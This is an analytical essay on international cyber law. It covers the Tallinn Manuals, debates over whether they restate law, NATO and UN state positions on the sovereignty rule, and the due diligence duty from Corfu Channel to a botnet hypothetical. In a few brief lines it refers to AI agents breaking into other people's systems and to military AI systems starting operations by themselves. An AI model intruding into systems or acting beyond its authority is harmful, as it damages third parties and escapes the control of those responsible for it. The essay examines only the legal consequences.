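Ingber thinks the imbalance may have been inevitable given how the project began. It was a response to something that looked like an act of war, and its first group spent years on the law of armed conflict before anyone drafted a human rights chapter. Part of the explanation may also be that human rights law is less settled on cyber questions. She does not accuse the experts of hostility to human rights. A manual on AI agents could become similarly lopsided if its organisers convened hacking specialists after a break-in like the one at Hugging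 Face and considered other kinds of harm only later.

### Choices behind the law "as it is"

Tanodomdej also doubts that the experts only reported existing law, and the 2013 introduction gives this doubt some support. To decide whether a rule was customary, the group drew on a Red Cross study and two earlier expert manuals. It also regularly consulted the military manuals of Canada, Germany, Britain and the United States, partly because these were public and many others were not. Its members included people who had helped draft each of those four. Schmitt, who had worked on both of the earlier expert manuals, writes that the conclusions on customary status ultimately rested on the experts' own knowledge and experience. This left a good deal of room for judgment, and the evidence came largely from Western governments and other groups of experts.

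Rule 4 of the 2017 edition is a good test of the charge. It forbids a state to conduct cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty, and so treats sovereignty as a rule that a cyber operation can breach. Gary Corn, then the senior legal adviser at US Cyber Command, argued that sovereignty is a principle behind other rules, such as the ban on the use of force, and not a rule itself. Jensen later proposed a third view, that sovereignty is a principle whose effect depends on the domain, such as land, sea or space, and on the practical needs of states.

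Jensen belonged to the group that had unanimously adopted Rule 4 as customary law. Its members could apparently agree on the wording even though at least one of them thought of sovereignty quite differently, and readers cannot tell this from the black-letter text.

Schmitt's main answer is that the commentary sets out every reasonable view on unsettled points, so governments seldom felt constrained and could usually find support for their own position, if only in a minority view. This is a fair reply to the charge of taking sides. It is a weaker reply to the charge of hiding choices, because the experts decided which views were reasonable and which questions were settled enough for a rule. Schmitt also warns that, in general, one member can dominate an expert group, groups can fall into groupthink, and organisers sometimes choose people for reasons other than merit.

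### The third edition

CCDCOE launched *Tallinn Manual 3.0* in 2021 as a five-year project, again under Schmitt. It said the experts would revise the existing text in light of state practice, official statements, the work of international organisations and scholarship. It also opened an online tool through which experts anywhere could suggest changes to the rules and commentary, a much wider invitation than either earlier group had issued.

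The project has taken more than five years. The Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Tallinn Workshops on International Law and Cyber Operations* (2023) gives the timetable participants heard in February 2022: consultation with states in 2024 and 2025, a finished manuscript in 2026 and publication in 2027. Drafting was under way by June 2025, when the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual* (2025) reported that two of the institute's lawyers had contributed on the peaceful settlement of disputes. In autumn 2026 the centre still presented the 2017 edition as its current manual.

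The organisers have not announced a chapter on AI. At the 2022 workshop, the possible new subjects were investment, trade and environmental law, and the centre's call for contributions did not mention AI or autonomous operations. Those plans date from before AI agents were breaking into other people's systems, and Liivoja writes that AI in armed conflict has since become a major focus of the centre's annual conference. The experts could still deal with AI agents in the commentary on existing rules, for instance by considering whether an operation that a military AI system starts by itself is the conduct of a state organ. They would need unanimity only for a new black-letter rule.

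## What states did with the Tallinn Manuals

In October 2018, twenty months after the second Tallinn Manual came out, the Israeli lawyers Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany published *A Rule Book on the Shelf?*, a study of eleven cyber operations. They found a gap between the manual's rules and how governments responded to real attacks. Since then, dozens of governments have published their views on the law, and most NATO members accept the manual's most disputed rule. It is much harder to establish whether governments also run their cyber operations differently.

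### Eleven cyber operations

Efrony and Shany studied cyber operations that took place after the first manual appeared in 2013. They drew on public incident lists kept by two American think tanks, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Council on Foreign Relations. This was sensible because most cyber operations are secret, but it limited the study to operations that somebody had discovered and reported. If a government dropped a plan because its lawyers agreed with the manual, the plan would not be on either list.

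For each operation, they compared the manual's rules with what the states involved said and did. They asked whether states accepted the rules and reacted in ways compatible with them. As Boer (2019) points out in *Lex Lata comes with a Date*, they could not ask whether states complied with the manual, because it is not a source of law.

One of the cases concerned Iran and the United States. By September 2012 hackers were flooding the websites of American banks with traffic, and the case also includes an intrusion at a dam in New York State. In March 2016 the US Justice Department announced charges against seven Iranians, accusing them of working for organisations sponsored by the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The attorney general said that the United States would not allow any "individual, group, or nation" to sabotage its financial institutions. But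 the department charged individuals under American criminal law, and in her statement the attorney general did not name any rule of international law that Iran had broken.

The American government had meanwhile enlisted other countries to help it deal with the bank attacks. The FBI looked into whether some of the banks had hacked back, and *The New Yorker* later reported that at least one had. In January 2013, Iran's Mehr news agency reported that the country's cyber police had uncovered the hacking of an American bank. In public, then, both sides talked about hacking mainly as a crime.

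A government lawyer could have used the manual to build a different case. If the Revolutionary Guards instructed or directed the hackers, the attacks were attributable to Iran, and the United States could have accused Iran of violating its sovereignty. But the manual would have been of limited help, because its experts disagreed about whether a temporary outage, like those at the banks, violates sovereignty. They also disagreed about whether planting malware without causing damage does, which matters for the dam. The United States may have preferred to stay vague because it breaks into foreign computer systems too.

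Efrony and Shany concluded from the eleven cases that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept the manual's rules, and that states showed uneven interest in making the law more certain. They described a "policy of optionality", in which governments invoke international law or leave it aside as they choose. A government can charge hackers, impose sanctions or retaliate in secret without saying which rule the other state broke.

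Their remaining finding was more hopeful for the manual. They thought the growing need for joint responses to cyberattacks might make its rules more attractive. This is plausible, because if five governments want to accuse Russia together, they have to agree on what they are accusing it of, and a ready-made set of rules saves them work.

### Is an unused manual a failure?

Other scholars replied in 2019. Boer objected to asking whether states follow the manual's "rules". A lawyer advising a minister needs to know what the law is now, Boer argued, so anyone who writes a manual for government lawyers has to claim that it restates existing law. That claim naturally leads people to compare the rules with what states do, and they are almost bound to find a gap. Boer also noticed an inconsistency in how Efrony and Shany chose their cases. If the manual only restates older law, operations from before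 2013 would have tested it just as well.

Boer points out that the experts present the first manual as the law of mid-2012 and the second as the law of June 2016. If states later behave differently, the experts can reply that the law has changed, or point to the leeway in the commentary. Schmitt predicted that states would reject some of the rules. He was "absolutely convinced" that the United States would treat a massive cyberattack as an armed attack even if it caused no damage or injury. This makes it hard to prove that the experts got the law wrong. Efrony and Shany's question is still worth asking, because a manual for government lawyers has failed at its purpose if they don't use it.

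Kubo Mačák, in *On the Shelf, But Close at Hand*, defended the manual by comparing it to a cookbook, which can influence a cook who takes it down only occasionally. He called such projects "norm-making laboratories", in which private groups propose rules, states react to them, and those reactions gradually become law. He added that even a state that repudiates one of the experts' interpretations confirms their growing influence. That is too generous, because a government that publicly rejects a rule has paid attention to the experts without being persuaded by them. If rejection counted as influence, silence would be the only possible evidence against the manual.

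Another reply argued that states were never likely to adopt the manual as a package, because they do not want to hand law-making to anyone else. Even a government that agreed with every rule would want to state the law in its own name. The reply also pointed out that governments have always chosen whether to accuse each other of breaking international law, and not only over cyber operations. This weakens the study's finding about optionality, because a state that stays silent after an attack may accept the rule but not want a quarrel.

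### Thirty-seven states on the record

When Efrony and Shany published their study, few governments had said much about how international law applied to cyber operations. In an earlier article, Mačák had urged states to take a central role so that nobody could exploit the resulting power vacuum at their expense. Many states have since published their positions. A briefing published by the Council of Europe dates the first of these to 2012 and a clear trend towards publishing them to about 2018 or 2019.

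By November 2022, 25 states had published positions, among them Brazil, China, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kenya and Singapore. ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Law Toolkit 2025 update strengthens global legal framework for cybersecurity* gives a total of 35, plus the common positions of the African Union and the European Union. Khotcholava's more recent count of 37 is fewer than one in five members of the United Nations. The two common positions cover many more states, 55 in the African Union and 27 in the EU, but a text that dozens of governments can accept is likely to be less specific than one written by a single foreign ministry.

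NATO members have been particularly active in publishing positions on the law of cyber operations. Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu surveyed those positions in 2026. Kasper heads the law branch at CCDCOE, the Tallinn centre behind the manuals, and Veersalu is a former researcher there. They found that 17 of the 32 allies have published their own positions, according to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*. Another ten are covered only by a declaration the Council of the EU adopted in November 2024. The other five, Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey, have published nothing.

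The survey found wide agreement among the allies that have published positions. All of them accept that international law applies to what states do with information technology, and none calls for a new treaty. They also agree that the law of armed conflict applies to cyber operations during a war, and that tampering with another country's elections can be unlawful intervention if it is attributable to a state. But several governments say they need to think further about whether data is an object that an army can attack, the question that divided the manual's experts. Kasper and Veersalu also warn that the positions vary in detail and that a state's silence on an issue does not mean it agrees. The figure of 27 allies is therefore better evidence of how many have joined the discussion than of how much they agree on.

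### The sovereignty rule

The clearest test of the manual's influence is Rule 4, its ban on violating another state's sovereignty by cyber means. The rule matters because most hostile cyber operations are too mild to breach the older prohibitions. A cyber operation is a use of force only if its effects are comparable to those of a conventional one, and unlawful intervention requires coercion over something a state is entitled to decide for itself. An intelligence service that breaks into a foreign ministry's computers and deletes some files has probably neither used force nor intervened unlawfully. If sovereignty is itself a binding rule, the operation may still be unlawful, and the injured state may be entitled to take countermeasures.

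The idea goes back to at least 1999, when lawyers at the US Defense Department wrote that an unauthorised electronic intrusion might well come to be regarded as a violation of the victim's sovereignty. In January 2017, just before the second manual came out, the department's general counsel issued a memorandum that was hard to reconcile with this earlier view. The manual therefore took a side in an argument already under way inside the American government.

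The United Kingdom, by contrast, denied that a specific rule of sovereignty prohibits interference in another state's computer networks without its consent. Mačák quotes its Attorney General, Jeremy Wright, as saying in May 2018 that "there is no such rule as a matter of current international law". On this view, a cyber operation is unlawful only if it breaks some other rule, such as the ban on intervention. The British government repeated this position in 2022.

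Few other states followed Britain in rejecting sovereignty as a rule. By late 2022, Austria, the Czech Republic, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Romania and Sweden had endorsed the rule, and so had Iran. The United States has been more reluctant. According to the summary of the 2026 survey by ComplexDiscovery, most allies think sovereignty is a rule that a state can breach, but the British view that it is only a guiding principle has some American support. In his Lieber Institute essay, Schmitt calls the rejection of the rule an outlier among states today, and although he has a stake in the answer, the public record supports him.

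What breaks the rule is much less settled. Kasper and Veersalu found agreement only about the clearest cases. The table compares the experts' views with the allies' published positions. It does not cover interference with government functions.

| Effect of the operation | Tallinn experts, 2017 | NATO allies, 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Physical damage or injury | Violates sovereignty | Most would probably see a violation |
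| Computer equipment stops working for good | Generally a violation, but no agreement on the exact threshold | Depends on the case |
| Temporary outage, deleted data or planted malware | Experts divided | Depends on the case |
| Negligible effects | Not enough | Not a violation |

For the cases in between, the allies would weigh what the survey calls scope, scale, impact and severity. Suppose an intelligence service wipes the booking system of a foreign port. Ships wait outside for two days and food spoils, but no machine breaks. Two governments that both accept Rule 4 could disagree about whether the operation violated it without either contradicting its published position.

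The manual's second test is whether an operation interferes with the work of government. For instance, changing or deleting data can violate sovereignty if it disrupts diplomacy or important national defence activities, even if every computer keeps running. But this test probably wouldn't cover a private port or most companies.

Much like the experts, governments have therefore agreed on a short, broad rule and left the difficult cases open. The experts recorded their disagreements in the commentary, but readers have to piece together those between states from dozens of documents. Even so, agreement on the rule is progress since 2017, when it was uncertain whether the rule existed.

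### Schmitt's explanation

Schmitt directed both Tallinn projects, so he is assessing his own work when he explains their success. He considers the Tallinn Manuals the most influential expert manuals and calls the second edition a "go-to" reference for governments. He says governments have used it to write official positions, negotiate at the United Nations and advise ministers during cyber incidents. He adds that it appears to have had even more influence behind the scenes, though he says the evidence for this is anecdotal.

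Schmitt thinks a manual can convince states that a rule exists, and his main example is sovereignty. More often, it changes how they understand a rule they already accept. The United States, for instance, thinks armies may attack "war-sustaining" objects, which can include exports that pay for an enemy's war effort. Most expert manuals reject this, and Schmitt thinks they made other governments more willing to reject it too. A manual can also draw attention to open questions and propose a new reading of an old rule. The Tallinn experts suggested that a computer system could count as damaged if it stopped working, and Schmitt reports that this idea is gaining support.

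He thinks timing may have been the most important reason for the manual's success, since governments urgently wanted answers after the attacks on Estonia, and on Georgia in 2008, and had little else to consult. "In the land of the blind, the one-eyed man is king," he writes. He also credits the range of views in the commentary, the consultations with governments in The Hague, the training courses and the government lawyers in the expert group. He describes most legal advisers as covering several subjects without time to master a narrow one, which makes a reference book useful even to a ministry that disagrees with parts of it.

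There is good evidence that some governments use the manual. Schmitt lists citations of it in the French and Danish military manuals, several Dutch policy statements and an Australian strategy on cyber technology. The French armed forces ministry discussed the manual in its position on international law, and the European Parliament passed a resolution acknowledging its relevance. Mačák adds that state representatives have described the manuals as a "roadmap" and as the first step in codifying cyber law. Some of the state positions that accept the sovereignty rule repeat the experts' wording, which strongly suggests that the drafters had read the manual.

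However, states that cite the manual do not always agree with it. According to its experts, an operation is coercive enough to count as intervention only if it can compel a state to do something it would not otherwise do, or stop it from doing something it would. The Netherlands agrees. Australia, which also cites the manual, considers it enough to deprive a state of control over matters that are its own to decide. Hackers who quietly deleted voters from an electoral roll, for example, might not compel the government to do anything, but they would take away its control of the election.

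Some governments may also agree with the manual for their own reasons. Iran had reason to accept the sovereignty rule without persuasion from a NATO-accredited research centre, because a computer worm made by American and Israeli intelligence services had destroyed centrifuges at its uranium enrichment plants. Russia and China have long wanted a strict reading of sovereignty online, partly to resist foreign criticism of censorship. Support from such governments strengthens the rule as customary law, but it is poor evidence that the experts persuaded them.

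Evidence of the manual's influence also varies by rule. Nearly all allied positions measure a use of force by its effects, as the manual does. But the manual adapted its test from the *Nicaragua* judgment, which governments could have read for themselves, and the rules on attribution come from the International Law Commission's articles. States would probably have agreed on these subjects without a manual. Sovereignty is better evidence of influence, because the experts took a firm position on a question that was open when they wrote.

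### The UN, the allies and a handbook

Governments were also discussing the law with each other at the United Nations. A small Group of Governmental Experts on information security, whose members acted for their governments, first met in 2004. Later groups agreed in 2013 and 2015 that international law applies to cyberspace. The 2015 report affirmed that state sovereignty, and the norms and principles that flow from it, apply to what states do with information technology. It also set out eleven voluntary norms of responsible behaviour, and lawyers have argued since then about which of them repeat binding law. The next group failed to agree on a report in 2017.

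Two rival proposals then revived the process. One produced another expert group, which reached agreement in 2021. The other, a Russian initiative, created an Open-ended Working Group that every UN member could join. The working group ended in July 2025, after a second mandate of nearly five years, and a permanent body called the Global Mechanism took over. When the working group finished, states were still arguing about how international law applies.

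The UN process probably explains much of the rise in national positions. The Council of Europe briefing describes how the discussion moved from whether international law applies to how it applies, and how states were repeatedly invited to share their views. Those invitations gave states a reason to write national positions even without the manual. But the UN talks cannot easily explain the sovereignty rule. The 2015 report affirmed that sovereignty applies but did not settle whether a cyber operation can breach it, which is the point on which the manual's experts and the British government disagreed.

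The two explanations also overlap. Schmitt reports that numerous states based their positions on the manual during UN negotiations, so a government could encounter its ideas through diplomatic debate. In *Interpretation Catalysts in Cyberspace*, Ingber adds that the manuals showed states where they might disagree. On her account, the manual could have helped produce a national position that rejects one of its rules.

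Allies have also coordinated their views. *EU Common Position on International Law and Cyberspace* (Osula, Kasper and Kajander) describes the EU's ambition to develop a shared position and be more active in the UN discussions, and the 2024 declaration followed. In 2022 Estonia's foreign ministry started a series of informal workshops on cyber law for members of CCDCOE and their partners (Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024). Governments that regularly discuss the same scenarios are likely to reach similar answers, so it would be a mistake to count each position as independent support for the manual.

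CCDCOE's *Handbook on Developing a National Position on International Law and Cyber Activities* now also helps states write a position. It covers the reasons for having one, the steps, the legal questions and the presentation, and includes a two-page checklist. The foreign ministries of Estonia and Japan led the project with CCDCOE and the University of Exeter. They held roundtables in Addis Ababa, Singapore and Washington in 2024 with 77 officials from 46 states, according to the University of Exeter's *New crucial guidance to empower nations to develop legal positions*. The organisers launched the handbook in July 2025 at a side event of the UN working group.

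The handbook came too late to explain the first wave of positions, since 25 states had already published theirs by 2022, but it could have more effect on the next wave. Mačák, Talita Dias and Kasper wrote it, according to ComplexDiscovery's *University of Exeter and CCDCOE publish cyber law handbook*. Mačák had defended the Tallinn Manuals against Efrony and Shany, and Kasper went on to survey the allies' positions. Her survey relied on the CyberLaw Toolkit, a public database that Mačák's university and Kasper's centre help to run. There is nothing improper about this, and few people know the subject as well. But Kasper's centre sponsored the manuals, helped states to write their positions, collected those positions and published research on how far they agree, so a convincing test of the manuals' influence would have to come from someone outside this group.

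### Saying and doing

In October 2018, five months after the United Kingdom rejected the sovereignty rule, its National Cyber Security Centre accused the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, of a series of cyberattacks. They included stealing emails from a British television station and trying to break into computers at the Foreign Office and a British defence laboratory. The centre said the attacks were "in flagrant violation of international law", but did not say which rule they had violated.

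Mačák works out what the government could have argued using the manual. Reading the television station's emails probably did not violate sovereignty, because the equipment there seems to have kept working. The government had a better case over the attempts on the Foreign Office and the laboratory, depending on what the hackers did or meant to do, because interfering with diplomacy or national defence can violate sovereignty. But the British government had just denied that such a rule existed, and Mačák thinks this is probably why it gave no legal argument.

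He calls this problem the "glass house dilemma". Powerful states often prefer loose rules because they can take advantage of the freedom. But in cyberspace, the states with the best hackers also tend to depend most on computers, which makes them among the most vulnerable. The United Kingdom, for example, benefits from a permissive reading of the law when it plans an operation abroad and from a strict one when Russia attacks it. This may also explain why so many national positions accept a sovereignty rule but leave its threshold vague. A government can then condemn serious attacks without giving up minor operations of its own.

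The case shows that a published position can affect what a government says later, but not that it affects what the government's hackers do. In late 2018, the *New York Times* reported that US Cyber Command had targeted individual Russian hackers to deter them from interfering in the American midterm elections. Outsiders do not know what legal advice the command received, or whether its lawyers had turned down a more aggressive plan. As Kasper and Veersalu observe, so many cyber operations are secret or deniable that written positions are often the only public evidence of how a state reads the law. This secrecy makes the positions valuable, but it also leaves researchers with little conduct to compare them with.

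France and Denmark cite the second manual in handbooks for their armed forces. These handbooks are likely to matter more to an officer planning an operation than a minister's speech would. NATO Allied Command Transformation, which promotes CCDCOE's work, says the centre's legal materials shape the legal part of major cyber exercises such as Locked Shields. Lawyers who have practised with the manual's categories will probably use them in a real crisis, especially if they have to give advice within an hour.

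Joint operations could have a more direct effect. If the Dutch government regards a planned operation as a breach of sovereignty and the British government does not, their officers cannot simply follow the same legal advice. The Lieber Institute's *Noteworthy Releases of International Cyber Law Positions* (2020) treats NATO's doctrine for cyberspace operations as a statement of the allies' legal views as well as guidance for their forces. The doctrine's current edition, from 2020, predates most of the national positions, and NATO is now revising it. Kasper and Veersalu want the new edition to build on the points where the allies agree. They also think the time is right for a formal NATO position, which would require the United Kingdom and the other allies to agree on wording about sovereignty.

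## Due diligence in cyberspace: a rule still disputed

Estonia could not prove that the Russian state had ordered the attacks of 2007. A government in that position can instead complain that the other state let the attackers use its territory. This complaint relies on the duty of due diligence, which would also be the usual basis for a claim over harm caused by a private company's AI agent. The Tallinn experts unanimously treated the duty as binding in cyberspace. Many governments agree, but the United Kingdom and the United States do not.

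### Mines in the Corfu Channel

The classic statement of the duty comes from the International Court of Justice's Corfu Channel case. On 22 October 1946, two British cruisers and two destroyers were sailing through Albanian waters near Corfu when the destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine. The other destroyer, *Volage*, struck another while towing her. The explosions killed 45 people and wounded 42, according to the Court's summary of the judgment, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*. Britain had swept the channel in 1944 and checked it again in 1945, so somebody had laid the mines since then.

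Britain argued that Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. The International Court of Justice (1949) found this unproved and never established who had laid them. It still held Albania responsible, by eleven votes to five, because Albania had known about the mines and had not warned the British ships. The court said that every state has an obligation not to "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights.

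Albania denied knowing about the mines. The judges refused to presume knowledge just because Albania controlled its own waters, and they did not shift the burden of proof. But because this control also kept direct evidence out of Britain's reach, they let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, provided that it left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had watched the channel closely enough to fire on British cruisers that May. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and the minelayers would have needed at least two hours. When the Court's experts ran a test on a moonless night, observers at an Albanian lookout post could see and hear a motor ship sailing past without lights. After the mines were found, Albania protested about the British minesweepers but not about the mines.

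Albania's duty was modest. Its lookouts reported the British ships almost two hours before the first explosion, so it had time to send a warning even if somebody had laid the mines only the night before.

The Court also held unanimously that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty when, three weeks after the explosions, its navy swept the channel without Albania's consent and cut 22 mines. It treated Albania's failure to carry out its duties as an extenuating circumstance. An injured state therefore cannot simply enter another state's territory and remove the danger itself, which is roughly what a government does when it breaks into a foreign server to stop an attack.

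### From pulp mills to the climate

Courts have developed the duty mostly in environmental cases. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, whose main award dates from 1941, the tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a privately owned smelter that damaged land in the United States. It required the harm to be "of serious consequence" and shown by clear evidence.

In the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), Argentina complained about a mill on the river it shares with Uruguay. The judgment raised the standard of care in two ways. A state must enforce suitable rules vigilantly as well as adopt them. It must also have the likely effects of an industrial project assessed before the project goes ahead, if the project may do significant harm across a border. This duty to find out what a mill might do goes further than the basis for Albania's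 responsibility, which was what Albania knew. Argentina could not prove its case on pollution, however. Cariboni (2010), in *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River*, quotes the judges' finding that there was "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had been insufficiently diligent.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice went further in an advisory opinion on climate change. Such opinions do not bind states, but they carry great weight. The Court said that states must actively seek the scientific information they need to judge a risk, and must not disregard plausible signs of danger. It expects more of rich states than of poor ones, and more of any state as it develops, but limited means do not justify undue delay or a general exemption.

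States must also take more care when harm is more likely or more serious. For the climate, the Court called the standard "stringent", because science has established the danger beyond dispute. It added that non-binding norms, including recommended technical practices, can help to show what diligence requires. It also responded to the objection that companies produce most emissions, explaining that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate companies, even if their emissions are not attributed to it.

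States disagree about how much of this applies to computers. Norway says the duty covers any hazardous activity that risks harm across borders, including cyber operations. Israel objects that a government usually controls, or at least oversees, a polluting power plant, whereas cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised. That objection holds for a hacker, who can rent a server in minutes without planning permission, but it is weaker for the company that rents out the server, which a government can regulate much as it regulates a mill. The "stringent" standard would be hard to apply to cyberspace because it rests on decades of climate science, and nobody has comparable evidence about cyber risks.

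### Rules 6 and 7

In *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, Rule 6 states the general duty and Rule 7 deals with compliance. A state breaches the duty only if five conditions are all met.

The duty applies only if the operation uses the state's territory, or cyber infrastructure that its government controls elsewhere, such as a server room on a military base abroad. The attacker can be anywhere. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, which collects governments' statements on the rule, quotes Norway as saying that remote use of a country's computers is enough. Australia and several other states include operations whose traffic only passes through a country, although a transit state may see too little of it to recognise an attack.

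The operation must also affect a right of another state. Private hackers do not normally break international law themselves, so in practice lawyers ask whether the operation would have been unlawful if a state had carried it out. Spying complicates this test. The Observer Research Foundation's *The responsibility to inspect* points out that cyber espionage can harm a state without being illegal in itself, and that it is unclear what a government should do if it suspects that spies are using its servers. The condition also ties due diligence to the dispute over sovereignty, because far fewer operations affect another state's rights if sovereignty is not a rule that a cyber operation can breach.

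The victim must also suffer serious adverse consequences. Patrick (2019), in *Debugging the Tallinn Manual 2.0's Application of the Due Diligence Principle*, notes that this threshold is fairly high. The Netherlands says that the harm need not be physical, and the Czech Republic gives serious consequences for hospitals as an example. Denmark excludes inconvenience and minor disruption.

The duty applies only if the state knew about the operation or should have known about it, which lawyers call constructive knowledge. Norway says a government is more likely to have constructive knowledge of an attack that uses well-known, easily detected malware than of one that uses a sophisticated new program. New Zealand thinks any binding duty should require actual knowledge. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the judges could infer knowledge from lookout posts and a narrow strait, but a government has no comparable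 view of the traffic in a data centre.

Finally, the state must have failed to take feasible measures to stop the operation. Its measures do not have to succeed, but Schmid and Erceiş (2023), in *The Attribution of Omissions*, quote the manual's explanation that "ineffective or insufficient measures" can breach the duty when the state could reasonably have taken better ones. They also compared governments' published positions and found several confused about attribution. The articles on state responsibility apply to due diligence in the ordinary way, because when the police or a regulator fail to act, the failure is the state's own conduct, whoever carried out the attack. Some governments instead present due diligence as a way around the articles when nobody can attribute the attack.

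### No duty to watch everything

The experts decided that a state does not have to prevent hostile cyber operations in general or monitor its networks for them. The duty depends on knowledge, and a state cannot know about an attack that nobody has planned yet. The experts also doubted that any government could defend against every threat, and they found no state practice suggesting that governments believed they had to try. A state must still act if it learns that attackers are preparing a particular operation.

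A government that had to look for every attack would have to inspect a great deal of private traffic, which is a good reason to resist a monitoring duty. Austria, Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, Ireland and Norway all treat due diligence as binding but say it does not require general monitoring. Austria adds that a state may not use due diligence as an excuse to infringe human rights.

But the experts' approach might discourage governments from monitoring their networks. The Observer Research Foundation points out that a state needs to monitor its networks to keep them secure, yet the more it monitors, the more likely it is to be liable for something it saw and failed to stop. A constructive knowledge standard reduces this incentive, since a state can be responsible for what it should have noticed, but governments disagree on how much they should notice.

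Patrick argues that the manual underestimates botnets, networks of hijacked computers that an attacker controls remotely. His example is the Mirai botnet, which disrupted much of the internet in October 2016. A botnet is spread over many countries, and each can leave the problem to the others. Patrick compares this with pollution, where states once had to prevent only the harm they could reasonably foresee. Scientists often could not show that an activity was dangerous until it was too late, so precautionary duties developed. Patrick thinks cyber risks are uncertain and serious enough to justify similar duties.

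The climate opinion has since strengthened this comparison by accepting that many small contributions can together create a risk of significant harm, even when any one state's share is difficult to identify. A botnet with a few hundred machines in each of fifty countries poses much the same problem. Even so, Patrick's argument is more convincing as a proposal than as an account of existing law, because many governments have expressly rejected a duty to monitor.

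Some governments take a position in between. Ireland accepts a duty to take preventive steps against an identifiable risk, for example when it is aware that people in its jurisdiction intend to carry out a harmful operation. Austria says that a state must have a minimum of infrastructure and capacity to deal with cyber incidents. Costa Rica lists laws against cybercrime and a computer emergency response team among its examples of diligence. None of these measures requires anyone to read private messages, so the objection about surveillance does not apply to every form of prevention.

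### Warned on Monday, acting on Friday

Suppose unidentified criminals use servers in a commercial data centre to command a botnet, which floods the computers that dispatch ambulances and schedule operations in a neighbouring country with traffic. On Monday morning, the neighbour's government sends the host state the addresses of the servers and records of the traffic. The host state orders the data centre to disconnect the servers on Friday afternoon, after hospitals have been cancelling operations all week.

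The servers are on the host state's territory, and the criminals' location does not matter. The harm to patients is probably serious enough to trigger the duty, though it would not be if the botnet had only taken a shop's website offline. It is less certain that the attack affects one of the neighbour's rights, because the Tallinn experts disagreed about whether a temporary outage violates sovereignty. The neighbour's best argument is that running an ambulance service is a function of government.

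Before Monday, the host state was probably not responsible, unless the botnet used malware so familiar that the authorities should have spotted it. After Monday, it can no longer say it did not know. It may take some time to check the warning, since a foreign government could be mistaken or trying to shut down a website it dislikes, but the records make checking fairly quick.

The main question is therefore what the host state could have done between Monday and Friday. If it has a round-the-clock response team and a law that lets officials order a disconnection, a four-day delay is hard to defend. If officials needed a court order, applied on Monday and received it on Friday, they may have done all they could. A poor country with three specialists and no suitable law has a better excuse, although Austria might ask why it had not built a minimum capacity beforehand. Any of these states could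 at least have answered the message and shared what it knew.

In a simpler example from Austria's position, a state hears that a criminal group on its territory has encrypted the files of a foreign ministry, but rejects the allegation and refuses to investigate. Austria calls this a breach. A refusal is easy to judge, but judging a delay requires evidence about staff, laws and working hours, most of which only the host state has.

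If there was a breach, the host state is responsible for its own delay, not for the whole attack. To obtain compensation, the neighbour would have to show a sufficiently direct link between the delay and its losses. That could be difficult, because the criminals might have switched to servers in a third country on Tuesday.

During the week, the neighbour might also want to break into the data centre and disable the servers itself. If the host state was in breach of a binding duty, this could be a lawful countermeasure to press it into acting, but only until it complies on Friday. If due diligence is only voluntary, the neighbour never had that justification and may be in the same position as the British minesweepers.

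### Voluntary norm or binding rule

The UN's eleven voluntary norms from 2015 include a similar provision, norm 13(c), under which states "should not knowingly allow" anyone to use their territory for cyber operations that break international law. The word "should" was deliberate, and governments have drawn opposite conclusions from it.

The United Kingdom argues that states, by calling the norm non-binding, showed that there is not yet enough practice for a customary rule specific to cyberspace. The United States says it has not identified the practice and *opinio juris* that would make due diligence a general obligation under international law. Israel takes a similar view, saying that national response teams exchange information and help each other voluntarily, not because they think the law requires it. New Zealand is "not yet convinced", and Singapore wants more discussion of how the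 duty would apply, if it applies at all.

Supporters reply that the duty is older than the internet and applies to cyberspace without a separate rule. Japan treats the voluntary norm as related to an existing obligation. France calls due diligence customary law, and the Netherlands says that breaching it may be an internationally wrongful act. Germany, Italy, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland also apply the duty to cyberspace, as does the African Union in its common position. ComplexDiscovery reports that most NATO allies regard the duty as binding.

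The British argument from the norm is weaker than it seems, because states can adopt a voluntary norm on a subject that binding law already covers. Canada, which is still studying whether a customary duty exists, says the norm does not rule one out. The American argument is stronger, because supporters of a binding duty mostly cite court judgments and their own statements, and can point to few cases in which a government shut down an attack because it thought the law required it to.

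Some supporters' positions are also less clear than a simple count suggests. CCDCOE lists Australia among the states that endorse a legal obligation, but quotes it as saying only that a state "should take reasonable steps". China says that no state "shall" knowingly allow its territory to be used for cyber activities that undermine national security or interests. This wording is mandatory but much broader than Rule 6, since a website run by exiled dissidents might count as a threat to a government's interests without violating any of the state's rights.

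The two sides are closer in practice than their legal arguments suggest. The United States also says that a state notified of harmful activity coming from its territory "must take reasonable steps" to address it. The United States and the Netherlands would probably give the host state in the botnet example the same advice, but they would disagree about whether its neighbour could take countermeasures if the host state did nothing.

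### What governments have at stake

Governments that expect to be victims have good reason to want a binding duty. Estonia argues that without it, international law would leave injured states "defenceless" against attacks from other countries' territory, particularly when nobody can establish who is responsible. Japan, Norway and Switzerland also value the duty because attribution often fails.

A country that hosts many servers is more likely to receive such complaints. American companies run much of the world's cloud computing, so a binding duty could expose the United States to a steady stream of demands. This may help explain the American position, although the official statement mentions only the lack of state practice. Britain's position on due diligence also fits its position on sovereignty. If, as Britain holds, breaking into a foreign server does not in itself violate international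 law, Britain can disable a botnet abroad without justifying this as a countermeasure. It therefore loses little by rejecting a duty whose breach would provide that justification.

States with weak cyber capacity worry that they could become targets if they fail to stop attacks from their territory. The Czech Republic, Denmark and Switzerland all say that a breach of due diligence may justify countermeasures. A majority of the Tallinn experts went further and accepted that, after a cyberattack grave enough to count as an armed attack, the victim might use force in a state that was unwilling or unable to stop the attackers. A country with few cyber specialists could be considered unable. France, which treats due diligence as binding, firmly rejects the majority's view.

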